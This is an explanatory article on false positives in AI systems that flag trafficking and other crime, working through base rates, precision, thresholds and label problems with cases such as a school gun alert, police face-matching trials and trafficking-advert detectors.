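# False Positives in AI That Flags Trafficking and Crime, and the Reliance on Expert Review

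## How a flag is produced and why many flags are wrong

Banks, websites, police forces, schools and charities use artificial intelligence to search large amounts of data for signs of crime. Some of these systems look for human trafficking, which means recruiting, moving or holding people by force, fraud or coercion in order to exploit them. Others look for fraud, images of child abuse, wanted people or guns. The systems flag a person, advert, payment, image or face as possibly linked to a crime. If there is no such link, the flag is a false positive, and depending on who acts on it, an innocent person can lose a bank account, their reputation, their children or their liberty. The usual safeguard is expert review, in which a trained person checks each flag and decides whether anyone acts on it.

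### From data to action

On 9 December 2025 a security camera at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, filmed a student in camouflage holding a clarinet at his shoulder like a rifle. The school district has a contract with ZeroEyes, whose software scans live video for weapons, and it flagged the clarinet as a gun. Trained ZeroEyes employees look at such images before an alert goes to police, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), and this alert went out. Police came within minutes and the school went into lockdown. An officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers told him that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student in the band room with the clarinet, in costume for a themed dress-up day.

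ZeroEyes does not regard this as a mistake. Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told the Post that sending police was better than not sending them. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) reported that the district's superintendent wrote to a parent that the system had worked as intended. The flag was still a false positive, because there was no gun. Whether the company should have sent it anyway depends on how the harm of a needless lockdown compares with the harm of missing a gunman.

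Most systems that flag crime follow the same steps as the one in Oviedo. They take in data such as video frames, the text of adverts, or a customer's bank transfers. A model, usually trained on past examples, gives each item a score that rises the more the item resembles what the operator is looking for. In trafficking work, the features that raise the score are called indicators, and an indicator can be a phrase in an advert or a pattern of payments. The operator chooses a threshold, and every item that scores above it becomes a flag. A reviewer then drops the flag or passes it on to somebody who acts on it by, for example, freezing the account, calling the police, or stopping the person in the street.

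*Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Western Australia Police Force's public page on a 2026 street trial, describes how the software flags a face and how officers review the flag. The software finds a face in the camera's view, converts it into a template and compares the template with a list of people police are looking for. If the similarity score for any pair clears the threshold, officers get an alert. They look at the two images, the score and the conditions in which the camera took the picture, then decide whether to speak to the person.

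A face-match score measures how alike two faces are under one particular method, but it is easy to misread as the probability that they belong to the same person. In a trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025, British immigration officials set the threshold at 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the passer-by is the person on the list. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that likeness does not establish identity beyond doubt, let alone involvement in a crime.

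Each kind of system uses different data. Advert screening searches online adverts for sex or for jobs. The Star's *How a US startup is using AI to stop human trafficking* (2025) describes how a tool from Marinus Analytics helped police find people who were advertising a 14-year-old girl. Payment monitoring flags unusual account activity as a possible crime, and The Fuller Project's *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* describes this approach at the bank Santander. Image and chat scanning checks what people upload or write, and it also sometimes flags the wrong things. Students at a Kansas high school sued their district in 2025 after a monitoring tool flagged art projects as pornography. Face matching compares a face from a camera or a crime-scene picture with those in a police collection. Weapon detection looks for guns in video, or on people's bodies with walk-through scanners.

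Each of these needs ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which past cases were real, to train and test the model. That knowledge is hard to get for trafficking. *The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026), a study of deceptive recruitment on job boards, instead treated adverts as risky when their phone numbers appeared on several platforms. Police use the same sign, but the paper acknowledges that a legitimate business may also put one number on many sites, so some of the adverts labelled risky may be innocent. Testing a model against the same labels will not reveal these errors. The paper calls for manual review of every flagged advert before any enforcement.

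### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose, though, that someone does know the truth. Every case then falls into one of four cells.

| | The case really involves the crime | The case is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **The system flags it** | Correct flag | False positive |
| **The system does not flag it** | False negative (a missed case) | Correctly left alone |

The base rate is the share of all cases that involve actual trafficking or other crime. Recall is the share of those cases that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

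Recall and the false positive rate each use only one column, so a developer can measure them on test data and they do not depend on how common the crime is. Precision uses the top row, which spans both columns, so it depends on how many cases each column holds. For most crimes, the innocent column is enormously larger. Precision is the number that matters to the reviewer and the person flagged, because it is the probability that a flagged case is real.

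### Rare crimes and the base rate

The formula follows from counting. The correct flags are the real cases multiplied by recall, and the false positives are the innocent cases multiplied by the false positive rate. Precision is the first divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A system that seems accurate can still produce mostly wrong flags when the crime is rare. Suppose a system finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If it screens a million cases, of which 0.1% are real, it will correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones. Reviewers will then have 10,890 flags to check, of which about 8% are correct. If 5% of the million cases were real, the same system would produce 54,500 flags, of which about 83% would be correct.

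| | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags (90% of real cases) | 900 | 45,000 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 5,000 |
| False positives (1% of innocent cases) | 9,990 | 9,500 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 83% |

The software is the same throughout, and the number of false positives hardly changes, but the number of correct flags grows fiftyfold. Human review improves precision. In the face-matching study *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people caught 80% of the false positives at the strictest setting. If reviewers threw out the same share of the false positives in the left-hand column and kept every correct flag, precision would rise to about 31%.

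Writing the same calculation in odds makes it easier to see how good a system would have to be. Recall divided by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the system is to flag a real case as an innocent one. Multiplying the odds before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the example the ratio is 90, so odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, or roughly 1 to 11. For a flag to be right even half the time at this base rate, the ratio would have to be 999.

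*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this to the risk scores American courts use to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. These scores predict future violence rather than detect past crime, but the arithmetic is the same. Typically, 2% to 5% of released defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and published evidence puts the tools between 2 and 6. One tool, COMPAS, had a precision of 47% in data from a Florida county where the base rate, on a broader definition of violence, was 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same likelihood ratio would give a precision of 12%.

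A low false positive rate makes a flag trustworthy only if it is also low compared with the base rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) identifies the inference from "false alarms are rare" to "this flag is probably right" as the classical prosecutor's fallacy. When the base rate is far below the false positive rate, most flagged people are innocent, however small both rates are.

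Airlines in the European Union must hand over booking records, including names and payment details, which authorities check against databases and pre-set criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would flag 500,000 innocent passengers a year. EU law relies on a human to re-check every hit. In their reading, neither the directive behind the system nor the EU's Court of Justice has addressed the base rate, and member states do not have to report how often the flags are wrong.

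Accuracy is a poor measure here. In the example with 1,000 real cases in a million, a program that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate. Researchers often report a better measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. But AUC doesn't measure what share of flags are wrong either, because it does not change when the crime becomes rarer. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 would be right in about 70% of its flags if half the cases were real, but in only about 10% if 3% were real.

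One remedy is to run the system only where the crime is more common, such as on certain travel routes or on accounts that already carry another warning. This raises the base rate and reduces the share of flags that are wrong, though probably by less than the table suggests. Innocent people in a suspicious pool tend to look more like the guilty than the general public does, so the false positive rate is likely to rise too.

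The false positive rate also varies between groups. Many tools count entries in official records, and people in heavily policed areas collect more of these entries whether or not they offend. Pollanen gives a hypothetical example in which two groups commit violence at the same rate of 3%, and the tool catches 62% of real cases in each. The tool wrongly flags 1.1% of innocent people in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed group, so its precision is 64% for the first group and 11% for the second. The model is simplified, and the gap in real systems may be smaller, but its direction is hard to dispute.

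### What the errors are a share of

An operator can describe the same number of wrong flags in several ways that give very different impressions. In a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, Western Australia's police sent out vans with face-matching cameras 100 times, to 43 locations. In September, when the count stood at 905,117 faces, 209 alerts and eight incorrect alerts, Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported the force's error figure of about 0.0009%. The final figures on the police page are 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. The force expresses its errors as 0.00065% of faces scanned and cites this as evidence of "a high level of system accuracy".

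That percentage divides the wrong alerts by all the faces scanned. Almost everyone scanned was not on the list, so it is practically the same as the false positive rate. Dividing the wrong alerts by all alerts instead gives an error rate of 3.1% (3.8% in September), or about one alert in 32. An officer who has just received an alert needs this second figure. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the list at around 4,000 people, while AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* puts it at 8,000. If the software checked every face against every entry, it made at least five billion comparisons. Dividing the nine errors by that number would give an even lower rate than the first, but it would not help the officer judge whether an alert was right.

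Even so, 3.1% is a low share of wrong alerts, and it is consistent with the base-rate argument. The 283 correct alerts mean that at least one face in about 4,900 belonged to someone on the list, a base rate of 0.02% or a little more. The false positive rate was about thirty times smaller, so most flags were right. With a false positive rate of 1%, the same vans would have produced about 13,800 wrong alerts. With 0.1%, the "false alert rate" that the Holyhead trial set as its target, they would have produced nearly 1,400, still several times the number of correct ones.

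Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reported a similar result for police in Essex, England, with one false alert in 383,356 scans, or one in 61 alerts. A single error is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. False positives were far more common in New York, which tried out weapon scanners at 20 subway stations in 2024. Police made 2,749 scans, which yielded 118 false positives, twelve knives and no guns, according to CBS News. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gave the false positive rate as 4.29%, again a share of all scans. If the scanners' alerts led to all twelve knives, 118 of 130 alerts were wrong.

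| | Wrong alerts | Share of all scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, to September 2026 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| New York subway | 118 | 4.29% | about 91% |

Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants the error rate calculated from the 122 people arrested. He argued that the real rate will be known only after their cases have gone through court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. If the aim is to judge the software, this seems to me to confuse a wrong match with an acquittal. A face matcher that correctly identifies a man with an outstanding warrant has not made an error, even if a jury later acquits him.

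Rowlings's figure would measure the quality of the arrests, which is also worth knowing, but whether someone is guilty is a separate question from whether the alert identified them correctly. Most of the correct alerts did not concern a new crime; police "engaged with" 146 registered sex offenders and checked on the welfare of ten people.

None of these reports gives the recall or measures the burden on people who were scanned and correctly not flagged. Nobody knows the recall, because a person on the list who walks past without setting off an alert leaves no record. Wernick and colleagues make the same point about air passengers, noting that researchers can count missed cases only in a controlled test, where the truth is known beforehand. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* estimates that the number of scans came to about 45% of the state's population,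 and no error rate measures the burden of being scanned.

### Where to set the threshold

The operator can always reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more cases. Lungu and Johnson, who study technology and public administration at the University of Virginia, compare the threshold to a control knob that vendors or agencies usually adjust out of public view. The table below shows the earlier example at three thresholds. The middle row repeats the figures above, and the figures in the other two rows are invented but plausible.

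| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 980 | 49,950 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 300 more real cases but also flags 8,991 more innocent ones, about 30 for each real case. Lowering it again finds only 80 more real cases, with about 500 innocent ones flagged for each. Developers plot these trade-offs as curves, but Lungu and Johnson observe that a curve cannot show how much error a society should tolerate.

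Agencies do fight over how these systems are set. British police forces successfully lobbied to keep a face-search system they knew was biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

If one is willing to put weights on the two errors, the right threshold follows. Let p be the probability that a case is real, given all the evidence to hand. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against an innocent person and C_FN the cost of leaving a real case alone, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

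p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case counts nine times as heavily as a wrongful action, the right-hand side is 1/10, so action starts at a probability of 10%. Of the people right at that threshold, nine in ten are innocent. This follows from the weighting, not from a malfunction. Anyone who sincerely holds that missing a victim is nine times worse than troubling an innocent person has accepted this result, whether or not they have done the calculation.

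Alaimo's defence of the clarinet alert uses the same reasoning with larger weights. He told the Post that school and police officials want the alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". If a missed gunman is a thousand times worse than a needless lockdown, an alert is justified at a probability of one in a thousand. The weak point is the estimate of the harm a needless lockdown does. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of alarm fatigue, and of what can happen when armed police arrive at a school expecting a shooter. Both belong in C_FP, and alarm fatigue grows with every false alarm.

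People do not seem to weigh the errors this way when asked. Wernick and colleagues showed 1,550 Finnish adults a scenario with 200 travellers, in which some were false alarms and zero to four were real threats, and asked whether they put security or privacy first. The answers implied that about 26 false alarms in 200 were acceptable for air travel. The number of real threats made no detectable difference to the answers, though under the rule it should matter a great deal. The respondents may not have had the scale of air travel in mind. An estimate of 500,000 false positives at 99.9% accuracy implies some 500 million passengers a year, and a rate of 26 in 200 would mean falsely flagging about 65 million of them.

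Courts have their own thresholds. Pollanen gives the usual approximations as benchmarks for comparison, not as legal rules. Applying the formula in reverse gives the weights these thresholds imply.

| Standard of proof | Approximate probability | Weight of a wrongful action against a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | over 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | over 75% | 3 to 1 |
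| Beyond reasonable doubt | over 95% | 19 to 1 |

The harm done by each kind of error depends on what action follows a flag, so one system needs more than one threshold. Suppose a missed trafficking case does 1,000 units of harm, an analyst's review of an innocent person's file does 5, and the arrest of an innocent person does 3,000. These units are invented, and only the ratios matter. Review is then worthwhile when the probability of trafficking is above about 0.5%, and arrest only when it is above 75%. A flag from the worked example has a probability of 8%, which is high enough to justify a review but far too low for an arrest.

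Practitioners seem to accept more false positives when a person reviews the alerts. The domain experts behind *MULTI-CASE* (2024), a design for police analysis software, wanted fewer missed cases from tools that an investigator steers, and fewer false positives from tools that run by themselves. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which also uses ZeroEyes, says the software sends an alert for anything that even remotely resembles a gun, and a human makes the final decision. Western Australia's police say an alert is not by itself grounds for arrest. Their commissioner said that each of the nine incorrect alerts led to a conversation and some questions, but no arrest.

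A low threshold for flags is therefore defensible, provided that a reviewer finds further evidence before anyone is arrested. By the formula, raising the probability that a case is real from 8% to 75% takes evidence about 33 times more likely to turn up if the case is real than if it is innocent. A second look at the same picture will rarely provide that, and Eurasia Review's piece argues that it isn't independent evidence anyway. The piece proposes removing the algorithm's suggestion from the file and checking what still connects the person to the offence. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which 23 American police departments had records detailed enough to check. Of those, 15 had arrested people on a face match with no independent evidence.

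## How trafficking detectors are built and where they err

United States federal law defines sex trafficking as recruiting, harbouring, transporting, providing or obtaining a person for a commercial sex act that results from force, fraud or coercion, or for any commercial sex act if the person is under 18. An adult who sells sex freely is not a trafficking victim under this law, even where prostitution is a crime. A detector therefore has to tell these adults apart from trafficking victims, even though both groups advertise similar services on the same websites.

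An advert rarely contains the facts that distinguish a trafficked person from an independent sex worker. It gives a price, a place, some photographs and a phone number. Any coercion happens between the person advertised and whoever controls them, and a trafficker has good reason to write the advert as an independent worker would. *Behind the Profile* (2026), the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's study of British websites that carry adverts for sex, draws on interviews with twelve survivors. One had not known that a man was setting up a profile of her until he took her to the first client. Another remembered police visiting the premises, asking the women whether they wanted to be there, and leaving when they all said yes. The officers missed the coercion even after speaking to the victims, and a program that has only the advert has less information than they did.

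Age is also hard to establish from advertisements, because every site in the British study gave 18 as its youngest advertised age, and some survivors said that other people had altered their advertised ages. A bank has even less information, since it sees only the amount, the time and the two accounts. Rent for a flat or a transfer to a partner looks the same whether the partner is sharing the money or taking it by force.

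Even case files don't always show whether an advert involved trafficking. In *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, a study for the US National Institute of Justice, Lugo-Graulich (2022) compared adverts with the outcomes of police and prosecution cases. For 12% of the adverts, the files had too little detail to decide whether the case met the federal definition of trafficking.

Developers cannot observe coercion directly, so they look for signs that tend to accompany it. They write lists of indicators, train models on labelled adverts, or search for unusual behaviour.

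### Lists of indicators

An indicator list scores an advert by a count or weighted sum of the warning signs in its text, photographs and contact details. One example is the Sexual Trafficking Identification Matrix (STIM), which L'Hoiry, Moretti and Antonopoulos developed with a British police force to pick out profiles for possible investigation (*Identifying sex trafficking in adult services websites*, 2024). It has 35 indicators and suits an officer who reads one profile at a time.

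The Commissioner's team automated 16 of the 35 signs and ran them on 62,900 adverts from twelve websites in January 2026. The signs included a phone number that appears on several profiles, the phrase "new to area", references to drugs, a low age and a long list of sexual services. The team found three or more signs in 59% of the adverts, a share that would change with a higher or lower threshold.

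| Indicators needed for a flag | Adverts flagged | Share of all adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 57,873 | 92.0% |
| 3 or more | 37,307 | 59.3% |
| 4 or more | 24,665 | 39.2% |
| 6 or more | 5,028 | 8.0% |
| 8 or more | 339 | 0.5% |

The count did not include an investigation of the people behind the adverts, so the precision of every row is unknown. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner warns that indicators are not evidence of trafficking and that some are common on such sites anyway. But a reader who sees the 59% figure alone could easily mistake it for the share of women who are victims.

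*Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (Rodriguez Perez, 2023) cites a 2015 estimate by Dubrawski and colleagues that 5.5% of escort adverts involve trafficking. That estimate is old and may not fit Britain. If it did, a rough calculation suggests that at most about 9% of the adverts flagged for having three or more indicators would involve trafficking. This assumes that every trafficking advert has at least three indicators. If 20% of escort adverts involved trafficking, the maximum would be 34%.

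The Commissioner's report calls its risk assessment conservative because 19 of the indicators were unsuitable for automation. Adding them would raise the count, but that would not help establish how many of the adverts involve trafficking unless someone had first shown that the indicators distinguish victims from independent workers.

The study for the National Institute of Justice tested 27 possible indicators of trafficking on 318 closed cases with 1,586 adverts. The researchers collected the cases from seven American states and used the phone numbers in them to find further adverts in large web archives. For most types of case, they read the files themselves and decided whether the facts met the legal definition of trafficking. For massage businesses, they mostly relied on outcomes that another researcher had confirmed with prosecutors. They drew the indicators from earlier research, interviews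 with investigators, and focus groups of survivors, sex workers, police and victim advocates. They tested them with regression models, which estimate how much each indicator matters when the others stay the same.

Four of the 27 indicators predicted trafficking. The strongest was a disguised phone number, such as one with emojis between the digits or numbers spelled out as words. Adverts with a disguised number were almost twelve times as likely to be linked to trafficking. Naming the person's ethnicity made a link over five times as likely, while assurances that the person was trustworthy and language suggesting youth each made it over four times as likely. Lugo-Graulich urges caution about youthful language because police search for it when choosing which adverts to investigate, so it was bound to turn up often in their cases.

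Many of the signs that investigators commonly use failed the test, and some pointed towards non-trafficked sex work.

| Sign in the advert | Why investigators look for it | Result | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New in town" or "limited time" | Traffickers move victims around | Over 70% less likely to be trafficking | Independent workers travel too, and the phrases drum up demand |
| Available 24 hours a day | The victim has a quota to fill | 10% less likely to be trafficking | Marketing |
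| Photograph of someone who looks suspiciously young | The person may be a minor | Three to four times as common in other adverts as in trafficking ones | Filters, or a picture of somebody else |
| Stated age under 23 | Adverts for minors often give such ages | Did not predict trafficking | Marketing |
| Screening of clients | A trafficker screens on the victim's behalf | Did not predict trafficking | A safety measure |
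| Several people in one advert | One trafficker controls them all | Did not predict trafficking | Friends work together for safety |
| Clients must visit, or must host | The victim cannot move freely | Did not predict trafficking | The worker chooses where it is safe to meet |
| Emojis | They carry coded messages | Did not predict trafficking | They save space and catch the eye |

The result for photographs is especially awkward because investigators named a youthful look as one of their top reasons for picking an advert. A reviewer who checks a flag by looking at the pictures may therefore be treating evidence against trafficking as evidence for it. The result for "new in town" is relevant to the British count, where a similar phrase is treated as a warning. The British market may well be different, but the phrase needs testing there before anyone adds it to a score.

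The study is useful for comparing indicators with one another, but not for estimating their precision on the open market, because 79% of its adverts came from trafficking cases. Flagging every advert in the sample would have given a precision of at least 79%. Only 9% of the adverts, about 140, came from cases that were definitely not trafficking, and adverts from the same case resemble one another, so there are even fewer independent comparisons.

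The earlier formula for updating odds shows how a flag becomes less reliable when trafficking is rarer. At a base rate of 5.5%, the odds before any flag are 55 to 945. Multiplying by twelve for a disguised phone number gives 660 to 945, a probability of about 41%. That is probably too high, because ratios from this kind of regression tend to be higher than likelihood ratios. With a ratio of four, the probability is 19%. At either ratio, even the best single indicator in the study would be wrong more often than right. An independent worker in a state that prosecutes prostitution may also disguise her phone number to hide it from police software.

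### Models trained on experts' opinions

A model learns from labelled examples which combinations of words, images or other features separate one label from the other. The meaning of its scores therefore depends on where the labels came from.

*Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* (Tong, Jones and colleagues, 2017) used labels from experts. The dataset, Trafficking-10k, contains 10,249 adverts drawn at random from a large collection covering the United States and Canada. It is old, but it shows the difficulty clearly, and later researchers have used it to compare models. Jones worked at Marinus Analytics, the company behind the advert-screening tool described above.

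Three annotators reviewed the adverts, two with over five years' experience of trafficking work and one with at least one year. They were asked, "In your opinion, would you consider this advertisement suspicious of human trafficking?" and chose from seven answers ranging from "certainly no" to "certainly yes". The software greyed out one option for ten seconds to encourage an intuitive decision. The process did not include finding out what had happened to the person in the advert.

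The annotators labelled 3,257 adverts, or 32%, as suspicious. If the 5.5% estimate is roughly right for this collection, at most about one in six of those labels belongs to a real case. That would not mean the annotators did poor work, since they were asked to judge suspicion and an innocent advert can look suspicious.

To see whether they at least agreed with each other, Tong and colleagues gave all three the same 1,000 adverts. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer on 83% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, since two people who tick "no" most of the time will often coincide. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

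alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people each called 32% of adverts suspicious at random, they would disagree about 43% of the time. The annotators disagreed 17% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.6, close to the paper's 0.62.

Agreement with police was lower. Two officers labelled 500 and 100 of the adverts, and they matched the annotators on an average of 62%, with an alpha of 0.42. The two alphas may not be comparable, because 62% agreement on a yes-or-no scale cannot produce an alpha above 0.24, so this one probably comes from a finer scale. Tong and colleagues call the gap reasonable because the officers knew only local adverts, while the annotators had seen cases from across the country. They may be right, but without outcomes we cannot tell whether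 the annotators or the officers were closer to the truth. A model trained on the officers' labels would have flagged different people.

The model takes the text and up to five pictures as input. It first turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that usually surround it, so a disguised spelling of "cash" gets a list similar to that of the normal spelling. Then it combines the text with the pictures and produces a single score. The paper compares the model with simpler methods and with people.

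| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not suspicious" | – | – | 68.2% |
| Logistic regression on 108 police keywords | 75.5% | 46.8% | 78.4% |
| The text-and-image model | 71.4% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Human | 76.7% | 70.9% | 84.0% |

All of these figures measure agreement with the annotators' opinions. A precision of 71.4% means that the annotators would also have been suspicious of about 71 in every 100 adverts that the model flagged. If the annotators wrongly believed that women who travel are usually victims, a model that copied this belief would have higher precision than one that had learned the truth. Lugo-Graulich names this paper as one of several that raised validity problems by relying on expert opinion without case files.

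Such a model poses the greatest risk to people whose adverts look like a victim's to an expert. They may be young, foreign, or new to the business and copying the style of other adverts.

### Labels from police cases, and what the model learns instead

Real cases ought to give better labels. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to use such cases in Memex, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that gathered over 100 million documents, mostly sex adverts and reviews. Police forces shared phone numbers and other identifiers from known or suspected trafficking cases, and the researchers used the matching adverts as positive examples.

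Confirmed innocent adverts were much harder to get, because police do not keep files on people they have no reason to investigate. The researchers hired experts to label some, but these were few, so they also took groups of adverts at random and labelled them negative. They reasoned that most of these labels would be right because most adverts do not involve trafficking. A few would be wrong, so the training data would include some victims' adverts labelled as innocent.

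The more serious problem was that the positive adverts came from the regions of the few police forces that had shared cases, while the random ones came from everywhere. A model could therefore do well by recognising a city's name. It would then score an independent worker in one of those cities higher than someone elsewhere with an otherwise identical advert, only because her local police had cooperated with the researchers.

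The website an advert came from was also a clue to its label. Backpage, then a leading site for sex adverts, supplied 52% of the positive adverts and 45% of the negative ones, a difference too large to be explained by chance in a set of some 600,000 adverts. Copied text was another problem, because a model can score well by memorising an advert if nearly the same one appears in both the training data and the test data.

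An ordinary test would not have exposed these biases, because the researchers had gathered the test adverts in much the same way as the training adverts. They proposed adding negative examples with matching locations and websites, removing place names from the text, and preferring models whose reasoning people can inspect. Each remedy works only for a bias that someone has already thought of. Even with matching locations, the negative examples are still random adverts that nobody has investigated.

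Hundman and colleagues write that nobody can validate the scores, even by reading the adverts, without a real-world investigation. They also report that in a single year, Memex tools contributed to at least three prosecutions and the rescue of more than 25 victims, and that one trafficker received a sentence of 97 years to life. A tool that gives investigators leads can be worth having even if many of the leads are wrong. But the paper does not report how many people investigators looked into and cleared, which is needed to calculate precision.

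Police who used the system wanted specific clues, which are easier to understand than one overall score, so the researchers began to add indicators such as movement between cities and several women in one advert. Five years later, in Lugo-Graulich's test, adverts that mentioned movement were less likely to involve trafficking, and advertising several people together did not help predict it.

### Shared phone numbers as a proxy label

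More recent detectors often use proxy labels, which are signs a computer can observe that stand in for the truth when it is unavailable. Rodriguez Perez found a lack of carefully labelled public data, so he wrote rules to produce labels automatically. His program linked adverts that shared details and marked some of the groups as positive, in one case because the group contained several phone numbers. He then trained language models on these labels. The rules save much expert time, but two friends who tour together and mention each other in their adverts could produce the same pattern as a trafficker with two victims.

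*The Trafficker's Pitch* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the study of job boards mentioned earlier, also relies on phone numbers. It labels a job advert "risky" if its phone number also appears on an escort website, and "safe" otherwise. This rule misses traffickers who use a separate phone for recruiting, and it flags any massage parlour that advertises for staff on a job board and for customers on an escort site with the same phone number, whether or not it coerces anybody.

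The rule affects some trades far more than others. It marked 9,558 of 16,041 massage adverts as risky, about 60%, but only 0.7% of adverts for clerical work. It also marked 45% of adverts that asked only for women. Some of these differences may reflect real trafficking, but some must arise because massage businesses are more likely than accountants to appear on escort sites. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that false positives could fall disproportionately on massage and modelling, which already carry a stigma.

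The biases that Hundman and colleagues described are stronger in this dataset. An advert without a phone number can never receive the risky label, and many of the safe adverts had none. The researchers removed the phone numbers before training, but other wording can reveal that an employer wants applicants to call. The risky and safe adverts also come from partly different websites. To get more risky examples, the researchers searched the web for the risky phone numbers and added what they found. Before duplicates were removed, 2,872 of the 6,484 risky adverts (44%) came from ten sites that contributed no safe adverts, so a model could label those correctly by recognising the style of the site.

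The paper does check its labels. Human coders read 420 adverts and looked for signs that earlier studies had linked to trafficking, such as vague duties, promises of high pay and requests to continue the conversation elsewhere. They found at least one sign in 96% of the adverts labelled risky and 5% of those labelled safe, which makes it unlikely that the phone rule picks adverts at random. But the check compares one set of warning signs with another, and a badly written advert from an honest massage parlour could easily have both.

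The final detector combines the votes of several models. The text of the paper gives it a precision of 99% and a recall of 94% for risky adverts, while the results table gives 96% and 99%. The researchers trained and tested on samples in which 20% or 50% of adverts were risky, compared with 3.3% in the data they had collected. If the figures come from the 50% sample, its precision at the original 3.3% would be about 77% using the text's figures, or 45% using the table's. Those percentages would still only measure how often a flagged advert has a shared phone number, and the share of flags that lead to a trafficking victim remains unknown.

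### Searches for unusual behaviour

Anomaly detection, the search for unusual behaviour, can work without labels. It takes records of activity, such as transfers, cash deposits or the number of adverts posted in a town, works out what is normal for a customer or for similar ones, and scores each case by how far it departs from that. Santander's payment monitoring is one example. Hundman and colleagues mention that Dubrawski and colleagues applied anomaly detection to figures for whole communities, which can draw attention to a place without casting suspicion on any one person there.

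Flagging unusual cases avoids copying an expert's mistaken opinion, but it does not show that those cases are criminal. A bank that flags the most unusual 0.1% of a million accounts will get 1,000 flags whether 500 of its customers are connected to trafficking or none are. In practice the bank will narrow the search to the kinds of unusual activity it associates with trafficking, which means it is using a list of indicators again.

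Innocent people stand out when their lives differ from the average customer's. A migrant family might put several wages into one account. Someone who sells sex independently might deposit cash at odd hours and pay for hotels and online adverts. But a trafficker who pays his victims' wages by ordinary bank transfer and then takes the money back in cash may look like any other employer.

Some detectors look for adverts that are suspiciously alike, because one organiser may have written them for several victims. This method has a similar weakness. Lugo-Graulich notes that people who sell sex often copy each other's adverts, especially when they are inexperienced, so a group of near-identical adverts may have no organiser behind it.

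### Whether newer language models solve the problem

A large language model can assess an advert without being trained on labelled adverts. Zhou and colleagues tried four such models on their job adverts, first with only an instruction to look for signs of trafficking or forced labour, then with more detailed rules and examples.

| Model | Accuracy with bare instruction | Accuracy with rules and examples |
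|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 42% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 81% | 79% |
| Gemini | 63% | 63% |

The smallest model gave both the worst result and the joint best one, which is a reason for caution about the whole comparison. If the test sample was the one with 20% risky adverts, a program that labelled every advert "safe" would have scored 80%. "Accuracy" here again means agreement with the phone-number label, and where a model's answer differed from the label, the label may have been wrong. So neither these low scores nor higher ones would prove how well the models recognise trafficking.

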